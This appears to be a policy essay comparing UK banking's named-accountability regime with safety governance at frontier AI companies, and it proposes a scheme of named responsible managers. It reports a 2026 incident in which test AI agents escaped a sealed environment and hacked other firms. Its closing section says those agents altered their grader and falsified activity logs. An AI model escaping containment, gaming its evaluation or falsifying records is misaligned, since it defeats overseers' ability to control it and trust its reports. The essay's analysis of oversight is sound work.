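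People may also say they understand a rule without being able to explain it. Bank staff interviewed for the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* thought that their organisations understood the conduct rules well. But according to Mishcon de Reya, the FCA was worried that interviewees could not describe what a breach looked like. If employees cannot recognise a breach, the rules will do little to change their decisions.

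Together, the surveys make it likely that managers became clearer about their responsibilities and kept better records. The most believable answers are about specific tasks that senior managers can check, such as handovers between managers, which 94% of firms said had improved. The surveys are much weaker evidence that banks took fewer dangerous risks, because managers cannot see which failures would have happened without the regime.

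### Judging the decision or the result

Psychologists can study accountability more directly by telling some volunteers that they will have to justify their choices. The effect depends on whether the volunteers expect to justify how they made their choices (process accountability) or only the results (outcome accountability).

In Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), business students played the head of a brewery and chose which of two beers should get extra money for marketing. They then learned that their choice had done badly and divided another budget between them. Students who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put less new money into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the results.

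Suppose a bank manager can close a failing loan programme now at a loss of £10 million, or continue for another year with a 30% chance of recovering everything and a 70% chance of losing £20 million. Continuing has an expected loss of £14 million, so she should close the programme. But if her bosses treat any loss as a failure, she is certain to be blamed for closing it and has a 30% chance of avoiding blame if she continues. If they will examine her reasoning instead, she can close the programme and show them the calculation.

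Judging people on their results sometimes works better than judging them on their methods, known as process accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those judged on their accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their methods, and their lead grew over time. The forecasters judged on their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge.

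The two results are compatible, because the forecasters made many predictions and soon learned which were right. A trader or a mortgage adviser may get similarly regular feedback, but a chief risk officer may see one serious failure in a career, and could retire with a perfect record through luck. Judging her only on results would teach her very little, so there is a good case for examining how she made her decisions.

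Under the UK's reasonable steps test, a manager's liability depends mostly on how careful they were, whereas double liability made shareholders pay however careful they had been. But a manager who knows that regulators tend to investigate only after a failure may still worry more about avoiding a visible failure than about making good decisions.

Even process accountability can encourage people to protect themselves. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Lerner and Tetlock found that people thought most carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. Senior managers know in advance that they are accountable, which should help. But they also know that a regulator will look for records, and producing extensive records is easier than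 making a good decision.

### Paperwork and caution

This problem had appeared by March 2016, the month the SMCR began. *‘Don't punish us’ plead UK's fledgling banks as new rules bite* (Reuters, 2016) cited a lawyer who had heard that some banks had a lawyer at every meeting, which slowed their decisions. Another lawyer advised managers to keep enough records to know exactly what they had done five years earlier. In Australia, the interviewees complained most often about the work of documenting reasonable steps.

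Some of this paperwork is useful. The mortgage manager who told her deputy to fix faulty checks would have a much better defence if she had put the instruction in an email, and the deputy would be more likely to remember it. Records are defensive when they exist only to protect the person who writes them. The surveys do not separate useful records from defensive ones, so nobody knows how much of the extra paperwork is wasted.

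References between employers have a similar weakness. Employees can take legal action over a bad reference, and Hickman and Brener heard that this leads some firms to write vague ones, which may not warn the next employer about a candidate. Yet 85% of the firms in the PRA's survey said that the references they received were always or mostly good enough to assess a candidate.

Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the SMCR had made the industry more risk-averse, and small firms were slightly more likely to say so. It is hard to know whether this is good or bad. Parliament wanted bankers to take fewer reckless risks, but a bank that turned away sound small businesses would also have reported more caution. Some firms blamed uncertainty about what they had to document, which suggests that at least some of the caution had little to do with avoiding bad loans.

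Managers can also avoid responsibility by sending decisions to someone more senior. This does not seem to be common, since 93% of firms said they were making decisions at the right level. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* argues that the danger could increase if managers come to see enforcement as rigid, because this might encourage an unhealthy culture. The warning is reasonable but mostly untested, because there have been so few cases against senior managers.

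### Recruitment, pay and blame

Before the SMCR began, banks warned that good candidates would refuse senior jobs. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. Of the rest, a few named the head of operations, who has a very wide range of responsibilities, or the chief risk officer. Others blamed a general shortage of people with the right skills. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) concluded that the banks' fears did not seem to have come true, and Hickman and Brener were surprised to hear that the regime had little effect on recruitment and retention.

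In *Held to account*, Blackett-Ord (2018) warned of a possible "brain drain" from the top of the industry, based on research in the UK, the United States, Hong Kong and Singapore. But half of those surveyed thought the level of scrutiny was about right, a tenth thought it was too low, and just over a quarter thought it was too high. Blackett-Ord ran a consultancy that advised firms on regulation, so it could gain business if firms were worried.

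There is little evidence that managers demanded much more money to accept the risk. Bosses of small banks told Reuters in 2016 that non-executive directors wanted higher fees. Shawbrook, a small bank, paid a base fee of £65,000, while Barclays paid its non-executives an average of about £212,000. That difference shows why small banks struggled to compete, but it does not show that the SMCR raised anyone's pay. Eight years later, Hickman and Brener's interviewees did not support claims that candidates were asking for "danger money". The early complaints may have reflected nerves about an unfamiliar regime, and the PRA found that those nerves had eased by 2020.

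Some managers tried to avoid responsibility by making their jobs look less important. A former regulator told Reuters that firms wanted to "juniorise" positions, and some senior bankers hoped to convince regulators that they had little influence over their teams. A person familiar with the regime's introduction said such attempts were not widespread and regulators were pushing back. Firms must have a senior manager for every activity, so a whole firm would find this tactic difficult, though one executive may still succeed in passing a responsibility to another.

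It is also unclear whether firms blame junior staff for senior managers' failures. The PRA received 104 notices about certified employees, the group just below senior managers, compared with the 16 about senior managers. But a bank usually has many more certified employees than senior managers, and they deal with customers and trades more often, which could explain the difference even if firms weren't shifting blame. To test whether they were, researchers would need to compare, for individual failures, the penalties for the people who made the mistakes with those for the managers who were supposed to supervise them.

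## Who answers for safety decisions at AI companies now

No law sets up anything like the SMCR for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Yet their executives, like bankers, take decisions that could harm far more people than their shareholders. The main safety decisions are:

- starting a large training run, which may produce a model with abilities nobody predicted;
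- judging a dangerous-capability test, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon;
- releasing a model to the public;
- using a model inside the company, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get;
- securing a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of it;
- reporting an incident to the authorities.

Using AI systems internally can be as dangerous as releasing them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents with reduced safeguards when they escaped their closed environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other firm. About 700 agents took part, according to the outside investigation that Slabe describes. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed. It attributed them to a misunderstanding that left the test environments unsealed, an explanation that leaves unclear who was responsible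 for checking them.

### Who decides inside the companies

Of the two companies whose rules are easiest to compare, Anthropic comes closer to having a responsible person. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, checks that it has enough resources and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post in October 2024, according to AI Productivity.

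Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the same risk anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review.

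Some of the officer's duties conflict, because the same person approves decisions, interprets the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic reduces this conflict by letting staff complain to another executive instead and by sending any complaint about the officer to at least one board member.

OpenAI gives more of the work to a group of senior staff. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, this Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends whether it is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

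A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. Its section on responsibility assigns compliance to two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees the risks in the EU. It does not assign any of the six decisions to a named person.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
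|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions | The governance framework gives no decision-maker |
| Judging a dangerous-capability test | Internal experts assess the risk, then the chief executive and the officer judge the assessment | The Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk |
| Releasing a model | The chief executive and the officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
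| Using a model internally | The officer approves relevant deployments, and some appear in a later risk report | The governance framework requires acceptable risk but gives no decision-maker |
| Securing the weights | The officer oversees the policy as a whole | The governance framework lists technical controls but no responsible person |
| Reporting an incident | The officer or another executive receives staff reports of breaches of the policy | Response teams follow an internal plan |

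Suppose OpenAI's advisory group recommends stronger safeguards, the leadership rejects them, and criminals use the model to attack a hospital. An investigator would have to find out who gave what advice and which leader rejected it. UK regulators faced the same task when they tried to trace responsibility for bad loans through bank committees. At Anthropic, the investigator could start with two people. Each might still blame the other, a problem the SMCR's approach to shared roles is meant to prevent.

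Company structures can also change faster than the documents that describe them. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. In August OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A UK bank that did this would have to update its responsibilities map and show which senior manager had taken over each duty.

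Other developers have internal oversight rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, found some provision for accountability in all 12 policies it examined, but these provisions differ greatly. In their 2025 policies, Google DeepMind left the final judgement to corporate governance bodies and Meta left it to a leadership team. Elon Musk's xAI planned to make individual employees responsible for particular risks, which is closer to the SMCR.

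AI companies do sometimes pause training or releases. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one type of training in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. These pauses were voluntary, so the companies can end them when they choose.

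AI companies can also rewrite their safety policies. Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in its first policy in 2023, and kept the post when it substantially changed the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July. An officer who ignored the policy might lose the job, but no regulator could impose a fine or a ban for breaking it.

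### What the law requires

In the United States, the binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides how to divide responsibility. Developers must also report the most serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not retaliate against staff who raise certain safety concerns. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer.

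New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties also fall on the company, and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Three states had passed laws on safety frameworks by August 2026, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. OpenAI regards Illinois's SB 315 as similar to the California and New York laws.

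These laws have gaps even for companies. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under its consumer-protection laws instead.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how a company should organise itself. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its eighth commitment, signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing serious risks at every level of the company. A board or similar body should oversee the risks, and executives should be responsible for those that arise from their work. An executive who does not run that work should support and challenge those who do, and someone should provide independent assurance.

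This resembles the division at a bank between the people who run a business and those who check it. But a developer does not need a regulator's approval for the people it chooses, and those people do not owe the regulator a personal duty as UK senior managers do. If a developer breaks the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot fine the executive responsible for the risk.

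The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is nonbinding. On 3 December the administration and company leaders set deadlines for four of its main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) notes that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

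An auditor could still help establish responsibility by asking who approved a test or a release. In banking, though, records of approvals matter mainly because a regulator can act on them.

The federal government can have more influence over releases than the accord suggests. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Blocking releases this way may stop a dangerous model, but it also makes responsibility harder to assign. If officials allow a release that causes harm, executives can say the government had the chance to object, much as Irish bankers cited their regulator's role.

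General law still applies to the people in charge, and an executive who lies to investors can face fraud charges. By October 2026, Anthropic had issued a preliminary prospectus for a share sale, and OpenAI was preparing for a share sale too. Once the companies file regular reports with the SEC, their chief executives and finance chiefs will have to certify those reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A chief executive who knowingly hid a serious safety failure from investors could then be personally liable for the false report, but not for the decision that caused the failure.

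### British rules for technology executives and bankers

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 already makes some technology executives criminally liable for certain offences by their companies. The Act covers social media, search engines and other services that let users share content. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the response. If the company then commits an offence, for example by giving Ofcom false information, the named manager is also guilty, and can be imprisoned for up to two years, unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent the offence.

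In January 2023 Conservative backbenchers pressed the government to extend personal liability to child safety. The resulting offence is fairly narrow. Ofcom must first find that a company has broken certain duties to protect children and order it to take particular steps. The company commits a crime if it then fails to take those steps and has no reasonable excuse. Its officers are also guilty if they agreed to the failure, knowingly ignored it or were neglectful.

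An executive therefore learns what the company must do before anyone can be prosecuted for not doing it. This addresses a common complaint about the reasonable steps test, that managers learn the standard only after something has gone wrong. But executives cannot be prosecuted under this offence for the original decision to run an unsafe service. A similar rule for AI would apply too late if the first failure were a catastrophe. The Act covers some AI chatbots, but not the training of frontier models or tests for dangerous capabilities.

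The FCA and PRA asked whether the SMCR needed a separate prescribed responsibility for AI, and the feedback was against one. Noon (2026) explains in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* that the senior manager for each business area answers for the AI used there. For example, the head of retail lending is responsible for a system that helps approve loans.

Making the head of lending responsible for an AI system used in lending keeps responsibility with the person who benefits from it and can switch it off. A single head of AI might know more about the technology but have little power over the lending business. But the head of lending may depend heavily on what the developer tells her, as TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, depended on the IT supplier SABIS. If the model fails, she may have to show the FCA what checks she made, although nobody at the company that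 trained it has a matching personal duty.

### Proposals to name or punish individuals

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required AI developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. An early version also required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, similar to a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. Wiener dropped the perjury provision, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. SB 53, also by Wiener, relies mostly on requiring companies to publish their plans and report incidents.

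ARI's blueprint, whose principal author is Iskandar Haykel, would revive the idea of a named officer by requiring each developer to name one person responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. Federal examiners would check that the framework met minimum standards and that the company followed it. The blueprint sets penalties for the developer but none for the officer. A regulator would therefore have someone to question, but could not sanction that person for negligence without a further change in the law.

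Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the harshest punishment, in a bill that would ban superintelligence and sentence developers who ignore the rules to 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A company cannot go to prison, so this penalty must be meant for people. But a ban on building something differs from a duty to manage it carefully, so the bill would not settle who answers for a badly run test of a lawful model.

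Slabe wants a new crime for companies, not executives, but points to American law that also holds executives liable. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), both about food and drug safety, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees. Officers could be convicted even if they had not taken part in the violation or known about it, unless they showed that they were powerless to prevent it. Slabe also helped introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, under which an officer whose negligence causes a death can face up to 25 years in prison. Congress could borrow from either model, but neither currently covers a decision to release an AI system as such.

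AI companies' own plans for legislation focus on companies and models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI proposed that a government body evaluate the most capable models before release. Developers would still make the final decision on release and could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Companies would face "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules. Khan (2026), in a detailed commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the plan does not specify a standard of care such as negligence. Without one, even a company could not tell how careful it had to be.

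Anthropic wants the government to have more power over AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that the company wanted mandatory tests for several severe risks. Under a draft bill from October, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. To stop the release, the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge. TechSpot's account of the draft mentions no duties for individual executives.

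*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that developers' and governments' decisions largely determine how dangerous AI will be. It proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The principles do not include personal liability. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*), so they could probably find out who made a particular decision.

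Congress may soon be more willing to pass such laws. Federal legislation had largely stalled by late November, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump could still veto it.

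## Would named responsibility work for AI safety decisions?

The evidence about named responsibility comes from finance, so any claim about how it would work at AI companies is an inference. Such claims are easier to test against a specific scheme.

### A possible scheme

The scheme would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer this threshold as an illustration in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would rather regulate companies than models because models change too quickly. For example, a rule based on the computing power used in training would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics.

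Each company would give six responsibilities to named senior managers:

| Responsibility | Holder | What the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Head of research | Starting large training runs, and stopping them if dangerous abilities appear |
| Testing and release | Head of safety | Judging test results, and approving or refusing each release |
| Internal use | Head of engineering | What staff and AI agents may do with unreleased models |
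| Security | Head of security | Protecting the weights and sealing test environments |
| Disclosure | General counsel | Reporting incidents and test results to the regulator |
| Resources and overrides | Chief executive | Giving the other five enough staff, time and authority, and any decision to overrule them |

The company would file a map with the regulator showing who holds each responsibility and who can overrule that person. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) calls for developers to publish a similar map that also names the body that must be notified of each override.

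A manager would break the rules by not taking the steps that could reasonably be expected of a competent person in the same post. As with the UK conduct rules, the regulator would not have to prove that the company had broken a rule or that anyone had been harmed. It could fine the manager or ban them from all six posts.

The company would also defer 60% of each manager's yearly share award, paying it in four annual instalments. Bank boards have often cancelled bonuses only under outside pressure, so the regulator could order the company to cancel unvested shares. Suppose the head of safety earns a salary of $500,000 and receives $4 million of shares a year. Just after her fourth award, she would have $6 million of unvested shares if the share price stayed the same. Her fine would be about $470,000 under the formula that the PRA used for TSB's Carlos Abarca, far less than the value of the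 shares she could lose.

### A release with nine tests missing

A hypothetical company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safety framework requires an outside tester to check whether the model could help criminals break into computer networks. Nadia, the head of safety, hires a firm to run 40 tests. On 28 May the firm reports on 31. It has found nothing alarming and expects the same from the other nine, in which the model works alone for several days.

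In April, customers tricked a trial version into writing malicious code. Nadia approves the release anyway, without asking for the missing results. She tells the chief executive that outside testing supports the release, but does not attach the report. Three weeks later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

| Step | TSB launch | Invented release |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | Abarca's statement covered the migration | Nadia's statement covers testing and release |
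| Early warning | Services that TSB moved early had problems | Customers misused the trial version |
| Outside assurance | A supplier's letter, with some tests unfinished | A report on 31 of 40 tests |
| Follow-up | He did not ask for an updated letter | She does not ask for the missing results |
| Information for the decision | The board's papers did not include the letter | The chief executive does not see the report |
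| Way back | Practically none | The company can cut off access, unless someone has copied the weights |
| Harm | Obvious immediately | Appears weeks later, and another model might have caused it too |

A regulator could fault Nadia for the same reason the PRA faulted Abarca. Both relied on an assurance they had good reason to doubt. Nadia could have delayed the release, limited it to a few trusted customers or shown the chief executive the report. She would then have had a good defence even if the criminals had still attacked the hospital.

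A complete set of tests would have proved more at TSB than in Nadia's case. TSB's staff knew that in a working bank, customers could log in and see the right balance. Nadia's model could still be dangerous even if the nine missing tests found nothing, because nobody knows whether 40 tests are enough. Her failure to ask for the missing tests is easy to criticise, but her choice of 40 tests rather than 80 would be much harder to judge.

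Abarca's supplier belonged to the same group as TSB. Nadia's tester is a separate firm, but her company pays it, which gives the tester a reason to sound reassuring. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as this did not affect the evaluators' independence, according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. That condition would be hard to check if the tester hopes for another contract.

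### Advantages over banking

An AI regulator would have very few people to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Ten companies with six posts each would give the regulator at most 60 managers, few enough to meet each one every month, whereas the UK financial regime covers roughly 80,000.

The decision to release an AI model is also easier to identify than most of the decisions that ruin banks. Bad lending can build up over thousands of loans, whereas a release happens on a particular day after someone approves it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies. Ten got at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, but only Microsoft explicitly named the executives who are responsible for managing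 the risks. Most of these companies could therefore add names to a procedure they already have.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may still be the last of hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. A regime limited to releases would not have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

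Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Managers in finance say accountability regimes have improved their records and made responsibilities clearer. A map of responsibilities would probably have told the engineers whom to warn, though that person might also have missed the significance. Investigators could at least have asked the manager named on it what she knew in May and what she did about it.

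Personal liability could also help a safety head resist pressure to release a model, because she could tell the chief executive that signing would put her career and $6 million of her shares at risk. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, makes a similar argument from his experience running a company that sold hair-growth supplements. He writes that personal legal responsibility kept him awake at night and made him want to hear about problems early. Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is not hostile to the industry. One executive's recollection is weak evidence, but it is consistent with reports from Australian banks that executives consulted risk staff more often under the BEAR. Neither source shows that decisions improved.

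### What counts as reasonable?

The most obvious objection is that AI has no settled standard for what counts as reasonable steps. Experts disagree about which tests matter and what the results mean, so a careful manager could still face a penalty because an investigator preferred a different test.

Banking has never had a precise standard either. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, and that supervisors have always relied heavily on their own discretion. But AI regulators would start with much less experience than bank supervisors, who developed their judgment over generations of inspecting banks and watching some fail.

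American negligence law partly answers the worry that a careless industry will set its own low standard. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was common practice. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue that AI companies cannot defend themselves just by citing common practice. By the same logic, waiting a week for nine tests would be a small burden compared with an attack on a hospital.

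Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, watching closely how companies apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. They think regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to design detailed ones. Companies could also commit in advance, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, by publishing which reviews they must finish before taking the next major step. A manager who ignored her company's published rule would struggle to claim that she did not know the standard, but companies would have a reason to write rules that are easy to meet.

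These replies are good enough for a case like Nadia's. They would not help much if she had finished every test and experts disagreed about the results, and a regulator should probably not punish her in that situation.

### Harm that no penalty can match

Some AI harms may appear years after the decision that caused them. The PRA has estimated how quickly bad decisions at banks come to light, but nobody has a similar figure for AI. Harm can also be hard to trace, since the criminals who attacked the hospital may have used three companies' models. The scheme deals with both problems because the regulator judges whether the manager was careful when she made the decision, and does not have to prove what caused the harm. Delay is still a problem for the shares, which may vest before anyone discovers the mistake.

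A catastrophe could also cost far more than any manager could pay, so personal liability would do little to compensate victims. But it can still deter a manager if her expected penalty is larger than her personal gain. If Nadia gets a $500,000 bonus for releasing on time and has a 20% chance of losing her $6 million of shares, her expected loss is $1.2 million and she should wait. If the chance is only 5%, her expected loss is $300,000, which is less than the bonus. Deterrence therefore depends more on the probability of a sanction than on the size of the catastrophe.

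A sanction imposed only after a disaster would come too late for the worst harms, so the regulator would have to punish careless decisions even when they turned out well. The precedent from finance is not very encouraging, since the PRA investigated Abarca only after TSB's launch had failed.

American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident, even though the damage could be much greater. Nuclear safety therefore relies mainly on prevention, and regulators license each plant and inspect it constantly. Personal liability for AI managers would likewise need inspections to support it.

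### Founders who can afford any fine

A founder with $20 billion of shares in an AI company would barely notice a fine that could ruin an employee. If releasing a model a month early raised the value of his shares by 1%, he would gain $200 million. If he had a 20% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter him. Cancelling deferred awards would not solve this, because he already owns most of his shares.

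A ban from running the company could deter an AI founder more than a fine, since he may care more about building AI than about getting richer. It is plausible that founders fear losing control more than losing money, but this is an inference. Prison would also affect him personally, but after the financial crisis prosecutors found it very hard to prove crimes by senior executives.

The other five managers would mostly be employees, so deferred shares could still influence them. The founder could undo this by promising to repay anything they lost, so the scheme would have to ban both such promises and insurance against the penalties.

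### A safety head who takes the blame

Naming a safety head could make things worse if she has no power to stop a release. The company would have someone to blame, and the chief executive could keep making the real decisions. In banking, it is still unclear whether firms blame junior staff for their bosses' failures. The 2025 evaluation of developers' policies found it unclear whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer owned all the AI risks or mainly advised the people who did.

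Under the proposed scheme, the head of safety can refuse a release. The chief executive can overrule her only in writing, and he then becomes responsible for the decision. If he gives the testers three weeks to do six weeks of work, he is responsible for that too. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention another possible safeguard, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

The statements should also specify who is responsible after the release. Lawyers at the British firm Addleshaw Goddard raise this question about banks, where one manager may approve an AI tool without being responsible for how it performs later. If Nadia is responsible only for approving the model, someone else must monitor how customers use it.

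Clear documents would answer much of this objection, but they cannot stop a chief executive from hiring a safety head who never refuses anything. A regulator that approved appointments could reject an obviously weak candidate, but a well-qualified candidate who was too obedient would be much harder to spot.

### The missing supervisor

The United States has no regulator that licenses AI developers or keeps supervisors inside them. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), depends on companies volunteering their models and is understaffed, according to the think tank Third Way. Without supervisors inside the company, a regulator might learn about Nadia's report only after the attack on the hospital.

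Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works because the bank cannot cut off the supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders and has real power to act as a last step. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit would have no power to stop anything. Even strong powers are not always enough. The Swiss regulator, Finma, had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

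Developers could start without a new law. Under one proposal, companies would pay into a shared fund for supervisors and give those supervisors a contractual right to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. Nineteenth-century American banks did something similar through the New York clearing house, an association that examined its members and could suspend or expel those that failed. Statutory supervision took over later. Three of the proposal's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt it. The authors accept that a contract would not bind companies that refused to sign, and that lasting oversight would need a law.

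Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers private certifying bodies that the government authorises and oversees. The law would protect developers that chose to join from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These bodies could bring in expertise faster than a new agency would. But if a customer used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital might be unable to sue the developer, which would remove one of the developer's existing reasons for caution. With so few companies to supervise, a small public regulator seems practical if it can pay enough to hire good people.

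### Hiding bad results

Managers who can be punished for what they knew may prefer not to know. The British offence of causing a bank to fail also has this weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar danger in AI rules that apply only once a company discovers dangerous abilities in its AI, since the company could avoid the rules by not looking for such abilities.

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests after the Hugging Face attack, and later found a fourth intrusion. A company whose executives faced a fine for every intrusion might hesitate to order such a search.

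The best response is to punish managers who don't look for problems. The law could require tests on a fixed schedule, make outside testers send their results directly to the regulator, and treat prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency. Nadia would then know the regulator had seen the same incomplete report. UK financial regulators have had more success against managers who misled them than against careless ones, which supports a strong duty to disclose. But outside testers cannot report on a test that nobody asked them to run, so the regulator would need some power to order tests itself.

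### Moving abroad

AI companies could threaten to leave a country that made their executives personally liable. Banks' fears that the SMCR would drive away talent mostly did not come true. This is only modestly reassuring about AI, because banks need a UK licence to serve many British customers, whereas an AI company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another.

A country with a large market could apply the rules to any developer that sells there, wherever it trains its models. Few companies would leave and lose those customers to save six managers from personal liability. A country with a small market would have much less power. Even a country with a large market could not easily enforce the rules against a foreign company that used a dangerous model only internally. Companies might also split into smaller parts to stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan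 think courts could deal with this, as they do in other industries, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents increasingly write code and run tests, and no manager can check everything they do. Executives might reasonably say they cannot answer for millions of actions that no one has seen.

The heads of large banks do not read every loan agreement, and UK regulators let them delegate if they supervise the work properly. Some firms argue that holding managers responsible for AI they do not fully understand is too burdensome, but the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand it, as HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports.

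Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every AI agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. They cite a rough survey done for a software vendor in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A head of engineering who kept such a register could show that she had limited what the agents could do, even if she had not read all their work.

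Named responsibility is harder to apply to AI agents than to employees. A manager can question an employee who fears losing their job. One loan officer's mistake does not mean the others are making it, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share the same flaw. In OpenAI's incident, agents changed the program that graded them and falsified records of their activity. A separate system should therefore keep the logs, but a capable agent might learn to deceive that system as well. If managers cannot trust the records, neither they nor a regulator can tell which precautions were reasonable. This problem could get worse as agents improve, and finance has no good precedent for solving it.

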